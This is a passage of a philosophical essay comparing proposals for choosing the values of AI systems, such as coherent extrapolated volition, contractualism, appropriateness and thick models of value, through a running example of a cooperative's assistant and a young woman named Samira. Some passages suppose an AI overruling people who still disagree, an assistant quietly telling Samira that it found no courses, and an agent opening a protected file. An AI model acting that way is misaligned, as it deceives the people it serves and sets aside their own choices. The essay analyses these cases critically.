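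The procedure can also be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favour a different one. Yudkowsky calls it an initial dynamic, a first method for finding out which method people would prefer. While finishing the essay, he decided that requiring broad agreement might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He therefore moved his rules about agreement out of the core of the proposal, so the essay has no settled account of how to combine everyone's wishes.

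Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares coherent extrapolated volition to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Yudkowsky himself made the connection in a post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, which describes combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species. The comparison is limited because Rawls asks readers to adjust their own convictions, whereas in coherent extrapolated volition a machine works out the adjustments.

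Yudkowsky also comes close to the veil of ignorance when he explains why the programmers should include everyone. A man called Dennis might claim that fairness requires him to own the world. Yudkowsky answers that he will delete the adviser's name from any advice before he reads it. Dennis can then recommend only a general policy, and even a selfish person in his place would not recommend giving the world to whoever asks for it. But this restriction applies only to arguments about the procedure. The people whose wishes the AI extrapolates still know who they are, and 80 per cent of them might agree to exclude the other 20 per cent.

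Yudkowsky admits that this could happen. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the first version, because he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the result and decide whether to switch the AI off. His proposal avoids relying on the programmers' list of rights, but it offers minorities much less protection than Rawls's does. Rawls's parties protect the basic liberties from the start, because any of them might represent someone in the minority.

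### A history that nobody has lived

Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together" answers part of the Hegelian objection to imagined choosers. He says the AI has to model how people would argue with and influence one another, including the social pressures that make them kinder, rather than work out who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Yudkowsky can accept that their wishes come from different ways of life, because his procedure allows people's way of life to change along with their beliefs. In this respect it is closer to Hegel's account of moral development than the original position is.

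However, people have not lived through or endorsed a simulated history. Suppose that in 1562 French Catholics and Protestants had seen a simulation correctly predicting that they would agree on religious toleration after two more centuries of living and arguing together. The French crown did grant Protestants limited toleration that January, and civil war broke out within three months. On Rawls's account, people came to value toleration by living under tolerant constitutions, which the French of 1562 had not done. They could have found out from the simulation what they would learn by doing so, but they would still have lacked the habits and mutual trust that come with the experience.

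A ruler strong enough to enforce toleration in 1562 would have had good reason to do so, because it would have saved many lives and because persecution was unjust. The approval of imagined descendants would not have been a further reason, since, as Dworkin argued, a hypothetical contract binds nobody.

### When the order of arguments decides

A simulated history also has to take one particular course. Suppose 100 people are considering whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. Forty conclude that it is wrong and forty that it is permissible, whatever order they hear the arguments in. The other twenty follow whichever argument they hear first. If they first hear about the animals' suffering, they treat later talk of farming traditions as an excuse. If they first hear about farmers who care for their animals, they treat the suffering as a reason to reform farms, not to close them.

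| Always reach X | Always reach Y | Follow the first argument | Result if X comes first | Result if Y comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 to 40 for X | 60 to 40 for Y |
| 55 | 25 | 20 | 75 to 25 for X | 55 to 45 for X |

In the first row, the order decides which side wins 60 to 40. All 100 people have heard both arguments by the end, so more information does not help. In the second row, the order changes the size of the majority but not the winner. The order cannot change the winner if the difference in size between the two firm groups is larger than the group that follows the first argument.

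Choosing the order at random would be fair to both sides, but would not reveal what the group really thinks. If a separate coin toss decides the order for each of the twenty, the chance of an exact tie is about 18 per cent. Otherwise, one side gets a majority by luck.

Yudkowsky's measures would give a better result here than a vote. The wishes of the twenty have a lot of spread, and the other eighty are evenly divided, so the AI would find no coherent wish and would leave the question open. But farmers continue to kill animals while people wait to decide, so leaving the question open has much the same effect for now as choosing Y.

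Many moral questions may be less evenly balanced than this, and nobody knows how often the order of arguments would matter after long reflection. Yudkowsky hopes that different reasonable starting points will lead to similar results, but he accepts that they may lead to different ones, each best by its own standard. *Positive Alignment* (2026) and some other recent AI research do not rely on the hope of convergence.

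### Which idealisation to trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that the same difficulty arises within one person. He considers the view that something is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. If you were a machine with a single fixed goal, such as making paperclips, we could increase your knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. But human beings have a tangle of desires, habits and principles. If idealisation is what turns this tangle into a definite set of values, we cannot choose the right idealisation by checking whether it preserves those values.

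Carlsmith asks us to imagine a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad arguments. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She now thinks that reading it would brainwash her, but if she read it, she would think that it had enlightened her. Even with full information, she would still have to decide whether the version of herself who has read the book counts as idealised. She could appeal to her own views about good reflection, but these may conflict, and if good reflection is whatever she thinks it is, she can never be mistaken about it. She could ask which procedure she would choose after idealisation, but that is circular. A process that turned her into someone who cared only about paperclips could also make her approve of the process.

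In a 2005 paper that a reader quotes in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch questions why someone who holds this view should idealise at all. We check the batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct and we would have no reason to check. Similarly, someone who thinks there are independent moral truths can say that a well-informed adviser is more likely to find them, but someone who thinks the adviser's wishes make things good needs another reason to require a well-informed one. One answer is that Clara doesn't want to act on a mistake. This is a good reason for her to seek advice, but it comes from what she cares about now.

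Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can advise us but have no automatic authority over us. If he imagines a version of himself who has a galaxy-sized brain and prefers some incomprehensible pattern of light to a world of happy puppies, he still has to decide how far to trust that self. But he thinks that if nearly every plausible version of you agrees that something would be a mistake, you have a good reason not to do it, even if they disagree about much else.

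Rejecting idealisation altogether would be worse, because it would leave error and prejudice uncorrected. Citizens who want segregation may want it because they believe false things about their neighbours. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the country of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. We may hold equally bad views without knowing it.

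*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a formal argument for reflection. It proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values when the burden of doing so is reasonable. It also shows that refinement can turn some zero-sum conflicts into opportunities for both sides to gain. This is a reason to reflect before acting, but it does not settle whether reading the novel would refine or corrupt the values of Carlsmith's altruist.

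A more cautious idealisation would count only changes that people could recognise as corrections of their present views. Fred's change would count, because he would immediately agree that he wanted box B. So would that of the father in Taylor's example, who realises that he was afraid of losing his daughter, because his new view explains what was wrong with the old one. The twenty people who follow the first argument fail this test, since those who reach X and those who reach Y can each say that the others were misled by what they heard first.

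This approach corrects prejudices that depend on false beliefs, but not every prejudice does. A man may accept all the facts about his neighbours and still want them kept apart from him. We then have to say that he is wrong, without claiming that he would agree with us if he knew more. *Position* (2026), a paper on what values AI should follow, similarly rules out deception by an AI even if idealised humanity would approve of it. Any such limit needs its own defence, because it does not come from what people would want.

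### Predicting a choice and making it

Even if a machine could correctly predict what a community would choose, the community would not yet have chosen it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make this argument in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, when they discuss who should decide which questions scientists study. They consider the objection that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values could choose better than scientists and funding bodies, who rarely consult the people affected. They accept for the sake of argument that it could. But they hold, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that people settle what matters to them partly by deliberating, so some of their values do not exist until they have deliberated.

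Heidari and Mohseni compare this with an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the name would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They still welcome AI systems that collect people's preferences and propose research agendas, provided that people set the standards for judging the proposals, accept them for reasons they can state, and keep real power to reject them. They accept that deliberation takes a lot of time and effort and that communities should reserve it for important decisions.

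The comparison with an election is convincing about authority, since an accurate opinion poll does not entitle a candidate to take office. But authority is not the only thing that matters. If people will die before a community can meet, acting on a good prediction may be better than waiting. A real vote can also be unjust, so the fact that people made a decision themselves does not show that it was right.

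The argument is stronger against extrapolated wishes than against an ordinary forecast. Voters can soon prove an election forecast wrong by voting differently. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would choose under conditions they will probably never experience, so its prediction could be correct even if they voted against the result. Habermas would say that the people affected must discuss the matter themselves, and Yudkowsky partly agrees. He writes that his procedure has "no moral authority" and that nobody who disagrees with it has to change their mind. He also expects people to decide more by direct vote as they become wiser.

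But in the meantime the AI would act on what it had worked out. Yudkowsky thinks that if your future self would predictably be horrified by what you now want, the future self's view may prevail. He does not allow people to do this to one another. If a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, he says, you should not claim to be carrying out the friend's real wishes, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives. A more accurate AI would remove the first reason and perhaps the second, but someone who had heard the argument and still disagreed would still be overruled.

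For some decisions, making the choice is part of what people value. Suppose Clara's adviser predicts, correctly, that she will take her vows and be glad of it. The prediction may calm her doubts, but the convent cannot treat her as having taken the vows, because a vow is a promise and does not bind her until she makes it.

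## Proposals for choosing the values of AI systems

Companies that build AI systems already choose values for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write principles, have the model use them to criticise and revise its own answers, and train it on the revisions. Neither method determines whose comparisons to use or which principles to write. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on suitable goals and values, have proposed several ways to decide this. Some adapt the original position, while others replace it with simulated bargains, local norms, fuller descriptions of what people value, or discussion among the people affected.

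Suppose a farmers' cooperative gives its members an AI assistant. Samira, a nineteen-year-old who works unpaid on her uncle's farm, asks it to help her apply for a nursing course in the city. Most people in the district think an unmarried woman needs permission from the head of her household before she leaves home, and the cooperative has told the assistant to respect local custom. The assistant could help her apply, refuse, or send her to her uncle.

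### Principles chosen for a technology

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, gave the first full account of alignment as a problem of fair agreement. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if they found it, they could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing it on people who disagreed. He adds that a system can't become ethical just by learning from what people do, because people may be wrong.

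One of his suggestions is to ask what principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance. He thinks they would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that runs part of the welfare state. But they would probably always want AI to be safe, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control, partly because they value their own autonomy. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In a strong version of this principle, AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people before it could count as aligned.

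Since Gabriel applies the veil only to principles for a technology, people can keep their own religion and morality in the rest of their lives. However, the objection that the parties' interests are not neutral still applies to his proposal. A party who values autonomy will want the assistant to help Samira, but her uncle might say that young people need guidance more than autonomy. The distributive principle the parties choose also depends on the alternatives they are offered and on their attitudes to risk, as it does for Rawls. Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, later tested people's choices behind a veil, but offered them only two rules.

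Gabriel largely accepts that hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. He suggests combining the veil with democratic procedures, which could add legitimacy because people would have actually endorsed the principles. He also considers starting from what people already agree on, especially human rights. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these words required, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Samira and her uncle could both approve of "fairness" and still disagree about the nursing course. Hegel made a similar complaint about duty for its own sake, although Gabriel does not cite him. Of the four communitarians, Gabriel cites only MacIntyre, on learning virtue from a moral expert, and Sandel, for a book on markets.

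In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common descriptions of a well-aligned system: that it does what its users intend, and that it is helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings with several parties. The assistant cannot follow everyone's intentions when Samira wants help and the cooperative wants it to respect custom. They also think both descriptions have the wrong kind of justification, because neither addresses the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align systems with principles that result from fair processes, and they expect those principles to vary with the context.

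This brings the contract closer to Scanlon's question of what people could reasonably reject, since the cooperative owes Samira a justification. It still faces the problem that Rawls raised against Habermas, because we would rely on convictions about equality to decide whether a process was fair.

### Simulated bargains

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of agreement but drops the veil of ignorance. It argues that an AI system should estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to, given who they are and what they want. The paper defines a contract as an agreement that people join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best alternative.

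To make this precise, they suggest using the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. The ideal arrangement *x* maximises the product of everyone's gains,

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x),

where each Δu is the utility that one person gains compared with having no agreement. If somebody gains nothing, the whole product is zero, so an arrangement has to offer something to everyone.

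No system could do this calculation for every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose less demanding methods that approximate it. These methods differ in how the system finds out what people would agree to and in whether the agreement covers one case or many.

| What the agreement covers | Real people negotiate | A system simulates the negotiation | A system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
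| One case | A citizens' assembly discusses the case | Virtual bargaining between models of the people affected | Precedents |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body sets priorities | Working out how much weight a decision would seem to give each person | Stored weights |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature passes a law | Universalisation, which imagines everyone following the rule | Stored rules |

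The system should choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the value of the resources the method uses. Suppose that, in an ordinary case, following a rule yields a benefit of 50 and uses resources worth 1, while simulating a bargain yields 52 and uses resources worth 10. The rule is better, by 49 to 42. In an unusual case, the rule might yield only 20 and the bargain 80 with the same resources, which would make the bargain better, by 70 to 19.

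A technical weakness of this calculation is that it depends on the scale of each person's utilities. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, Nash's solution selects the same arrangement, so nobody has to measure different people's welfare on a common scale. But the product of the gains becomes ten times as large while the costs stay the same, so the system may choose a different method. Levine and colleagues would have to fix a scale for everyone's utility, which is one of the things Nash's solution was designed to avoid.

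The researchers tested the general idea by giving four language models 240 short cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file on a shared drive when he cannot be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the 120 hard cases, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. When told to follow rules, the models did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a bargain, they were nearly perfect on both but gave the longest answers. When told to choose a method first, they were accurate on most cases and gave shorter answers. This last prompt helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

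The researchers set the correct answers themselves, by asking what a bargain for mutual benefit would produce. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow this method when told to, and can often recognise when they need it, but not that the method gives the right answer. The hard cases also leave out the most difficult conflicts, because everybody in them gains from breaking the rule, whereas Samira's uncle may gain nothing from her leaving.

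Simulated bargaining meets Sandel's objection better than Rawls's veil of ignorance does, because the system can take account of a person's particular attachments. If an absent collaborator is known to be fiercely protective of his privacy, a good simulation will include that fact. Similarly, a surgeon treats an unconscious patient according to the patient's own values. But the comparison justifies acting on a prediction only while the person cannot answer. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party and agreed to late music. An exception is reasonable because they really agreed, and a prediction that they would have agreed would be a much weaker justification.

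The proposal also has a fault that Rawls found in bargaining. Suppose that utility is the same as money, and that Samira and her uncle would have 100 a week to share if she trained with his support. If they reach no agreement, she stays on the farm, where he gets 50 and she gets 10. Maximising the product of their gains gives each of them their fallback plus half of the extra 40, so he receives 70 and she receives 30. If a student grant allowed her to leave and live on 30 without his support, they would have only 20 extra to divide, so he would receive 60 and she would receive 40. The supposedly fair terms shift by 10 because her alternatives have improved, although neither her needs nor her contribution has changed. Banning coercion does not correct this, because Samira can have few alternatives without anyone threatening her.

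Levine and colleagues allow that a contract might aim at something other than mutual benefit, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Two of those colleagues, Gabriel and Matija Franklin, recommend a change of this kind in a separate comment, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, which suggests a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This would remove Samira's disadvantage, but the system would then need a way to determine which facts about people impartial reasoners should ignore, a question Rawls used the veil to answer.

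Levine and colleagues take universalisation from Kant and acknowledge that it assumes some criterion for deciding which policies the bargainers would accept. A system can predict what would happen if every young woman left home to study without permission, but it needs such a criterion to judge whether that would be a loss of order or a gain in freedom. This is close to Hegel's claim that Kant's test borrows its content from elsewhere, though Levine and colleagues do not mention him here.

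### Acting appropriately

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the search for principles that everyone would accept. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they start from how people manage to live together while disagreeing. A joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be out of place in a company's technical support, so no single standard of behaviour serves both. They conclude that AI systems should learn what is appropriate in each setting.

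They define appropriateness in terms of conventions, sanctions and norms. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything that people say or do to convey approval or disapproval. A norm exists among strangers when people across a large group conventionally express approval of some behaviour or disapproval of its opposite. Behaviour towards strangers is appropriate when it fits such norms. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, and others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone. Among friends and family, what is appropriate depends more on their own history, such as who paid for dinner last time.

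By this definition, if Samira's neighbours routinely shun women who leave home without permission, the district has a norm against doing so, even if the norm is neither fair nor useful. Leibo and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that people once considered slavery appropriate, and cite research showing that co-workers expect women more often than men to take on unrewarding tasks. They deny that "appropriate" can be translated as "morally good".

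In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), much the same group criticises what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would end up with the same ethics if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. Their main example of a proposal that relies on the assumption is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They object that deep disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. This is reasonable evidence about what to expect in practice, but it cannot refute a claim about ideal conditions that nobody has experienced. Yudkowsky also planned for disagreement, since his AI would leave people's options open wherever their wishes diverged.

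For these authors, the main question is "How can we live together?" They answer that societies hold together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, which they compare to the stitches in a quilt, an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty. The losing side in a court case may obey because it regards the court as legitimate, because the state would otherwise force it to, because it benefits from the system as a whole, or out of habit. Opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws without coming to share each other's values.

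They draw four requirements for AI from this account. A system needs information about its setting, including people's roles and local practices. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within wider limits set by society. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release. Authority over them should be spread among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single group or machine can dominate. The earlier paper adds that every decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, and that society must keep the losers engaged.

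Leibo and colleagues avoid the objection that an imagined chooser stands outside every way of life. They cite Walzer's *Thick and Thin* for the view that people's actual morality is detailed and local, and that a supposedly neutral minimum brings in assumptions from a particular culture. Walzer still believed that almost every society recognises a minimal code, but they go further and doubt that people can tell from the inside which of their rules other cultures share. Their 2025 paper does not cite Hegel, Sandel, MacIntyre or Taylor. Its emphasis on institutions may remind readers of Hegel's idea of ethical life, but Hegel thought good institutions realise freedom, while Leibo and colleagues treat them as tools for coexistence.

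These proposals face a worse version of Walzer's difficulty with the caste society, because they define norms by what people approve of and punish. A system that keeps learning from such reactions would learn most from the people who react most. If Samira's neighbours complain whenever the assistant helps young women leave, and the women are afraid to say that it helped them, the assistant will learn to stop helping them.

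### Values with their reasons

Sandel complained that liberal politics treats religious duties like any other preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a general version of this complaint about preference data, which don't show whether a choice came from a person's values or from addiction, advertising or social pressure. For example, someone may put a career before relationships out of ambition or because they are giving in to others' expectations.

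Preference data also omit people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful posts and another does the opposite, the rankings don't show that the first group thinks free speech helps people find the truth while the second is worried about human dignity. A moral disagreement that people could discuss therefore looks like a difference in taste. For the same reason, the change from accepting slavery to condemning it looks like any other change in what people happen to want. Researchers sometimes correct preferences for ignorance or addiction, but deciding what counts as either requires judgements that the preferences do not contain.

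Written principles keep some of the reasons behind values, but Edelman and colleagues think they leave too much to the model's interpretation. A moderation system told to remove hateful language may ban members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent values together with the reasons for them, their connections to other values and the social norms around them. They compare such a model to a grammar, because it would limit what can count as a value without determining which values anyone should hold. If a user asked for help with her health, for example, a system using such a model might find out that she wanted energy and joy rather than the longest possible life.

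Edelman and colleagues would apply the same models to institutions, which they call aligning the "full stack". Suppose a user wants meaningful connection with other people. A recommendation system turns this into time spent on the site, its owners turn that into daily active users, and investors turn it into quarterly revenue. Each organisation may meet its own target while the user becomes lonelier. Aligning the recommendation system with its owners' intentions would not help her, because the owners answer to the market. Edelman and colleagues therefore want companies, markets and regulators to use measures that track what the user cared about, and want regulation to adapt faster. Hegel would have approved of attending to institutions as well as individual choices, and his remark about people who profit by showing us that our comfort is really discomfort fits the example well. This is only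 a resemblance, since they take the word "thick" from philosophers' work on evaluative concepts and from anthropology.

*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same people, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, draws more directly on a communitarian, Charles Taylor, and his account of values. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in such a case had become wiser. This closely resembles Taylor's method of comparing two outlooks by asking whether moving from one to the other is an improvement. About 89 per cent of participants thought the outcome was fair, even if the others had not judged their own value the wisest. But people may accept a procedure as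 fair and still be wrong about abortion, and the participants all lived in one country.

Thick models answer the complaint that Rawls's primary goods ignore what particular people care about, but they are not neutral. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions. Samira's uncle may regard her interest in a city career as a fad, while she may regard his belief in obedience as the result of social pressure. Edelman and colleagues suggest asking whether people would endorse a change in their values on reflection. But reflection may not identify the right change, as in the case of Carlsmith's altruist, who would endorse egoism after reading a certain novel. Thick models are also still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues say. So far, the proposal gives a better account of what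 developers lose when they rely on clicks and rankings than of what to do when two well-supported values conflict.

### Asking the people affected

If an imagined agreement has no authority, developers can seek actual agreement instead. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting list matched those in the company's own constitution, so consulting the public produced a different set of principles. The company still chose the question, the country and how to turn the votes into training material.

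Another experiment let people respond to one another's arguments. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a group statement, and the members criticised the draft before the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not. Leibo and colleagues associate this work with the search for a hidden goal that everyone's better self would share. That seems unfair, because a group can find something its members are willing to say together without assuming that they agree underneath. However, the members only had to endorse a text, not live under a rule that some of them had opposed.

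When people have to choose a rule, the method of counting votes can matter as much as their opinions. Suppose the cooperative has three equally large groups of members, who rank the assistant's options differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want Samira to get an answer | Help her | Send her to her uncle | Refuse |
| Defend the custom | Send her to her uncle | Refuse | Help her |
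| Want the assistant to stay out of family matters | Refuse | Help her | Send her to her uncle |

Two of the three groups prefer helping her over sending her to her uncle, two prefer sending her to her uncle over refusing, and two prefer refusing over helping her. Whichever option the cooperative adopts, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel discusses the general form of this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any way of combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must violate some condition that seems reasonable. Gabriel does not conclude that voting is useless. Developers who say they follow the public's values are also choosing how to combine them.

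Participation meets Dworkin's objection better than any veil of ignorance does, and it includes the knowledge that Benhabib and Habermas thought Rawls had left out. But it does not guarantee justice, because the heads of households may outnumber the young women or be the cooperative's only members. Even if Samira has a vote, she has to use it in front of people she depends on.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends putting less effort into involving people in training AI and more into making AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. Its model is the unelected official. People rarely vote on a public health official's decisions, but they have reason to accept them if elected bodies oversee the institution and the official can give reasonable justifications that people can challenge. An assistant that refused Samira would then have to say why, and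 she would need somewhere to complain. The proposal is modest and practical, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what she would want under ideal conditions. But she can only complain about a refusal she notices. If the assistant told her it could find no suitable courses, she might never learn that the cooperative had made a decision about her.

### Declining an unjust local norm

A Kantian will ask what standard would allow an AI system to reject a norm its community supports. If the only standard is the norm itself, the assistant has to send Samira to her uncle.

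Leibo and colleagues answer that a community may customise a system only within "broader societal constraints", and that the company providing the underlying model would keep basic safety guardrails. So national law might entitle Samira to apply without permission even if the district disapproves. They also say that many societies condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, and that liberal democracies have good practical reasons to defend principles that protect pluralism. They deny that these principles are timeless, and call their position "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism."

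Deferring to the wider community's norms works when they are better than the narrower community's. In the United States, the federal government forced southern states to desegregate their schools. The paper uses this example to show that people can obey a rule they dislike. But the wider authority may be the unjust one. Before the Civil War, federal law required people in free states to return fugitive slaves, and a system that deferred to the wider norm would have helped to catch them. The provider's guardrails do not solve this problem, because the provider also has to decide what to put in them.

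Leibo and colleagues also judge a practice by whether it keeps disagreement from turning into destructive conflict. Samira's district may be peaceful because the women have nowhere to go. Enforcing desegregation provoked more open conflict, at least at first, than leaving the schools segregated would have. Some unjust arrangements have stayed peaceful for centuries, which weakens the reply that an unjust peace is unlikely to last. To say that desegregation was right even while it caused unrest, Leibo and colleagues need a reason why some people's claims deserve protection even when protecting them reduces stability.

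Edelman and colleagues can say more about this case, because their models are meant to represent reasons. A system could recognise that people defend the custom as a way to keep young women safe, and that a nursing college with supervised housing would also keep them safe. This is Walzer's kind of criticism, and it may persuade the uncle where an appeal to rights would not. It fails if, after reflection, he still values obedience for its own sake. Levine and colleagues would ask whether Samira would agree to the custom in a free negotiation. That gives her a say that local approval does not, although under their formula her poor alternatives would reduce what she could ask for.

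Gabriel says that only a naive relativist would let whoever governs a territory decide how AI is used there, and that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. He looks to human rights for these limits, but notes that prohibitions on harming people have more support around the world than duties to provide education or health care. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. This warning applies to human rights documents as well as local customs, so the limits have to stay open to criticism.

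The assistant could use O'Neill's Kantian test without imagining an original position, although none of these proposals adopts it. O'Neill asks whether the people an arrangement constrains could refuse or renegotiate it. Samira cannot, because she has no wages and the custom gives the decision to someone else. The assistant therefore has a reason not to treat her past obedience as consent or assume that the district's approval includes hers.

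Leibo and colleagues are still right to worry about a few companies imposing their morality on everyone else. But helping Samira fill in a form imposes little on her uncle, who can keep arguing with her and can refuse to pay. If the assistant sent her to him instead, it would be helping the district enforce its custom. A developer needs much less justification to refuse to enforce a norm against someone who objects to it than to try to abolish the norm. The claim that an adult may apply for a course is enough to justify the refusal.
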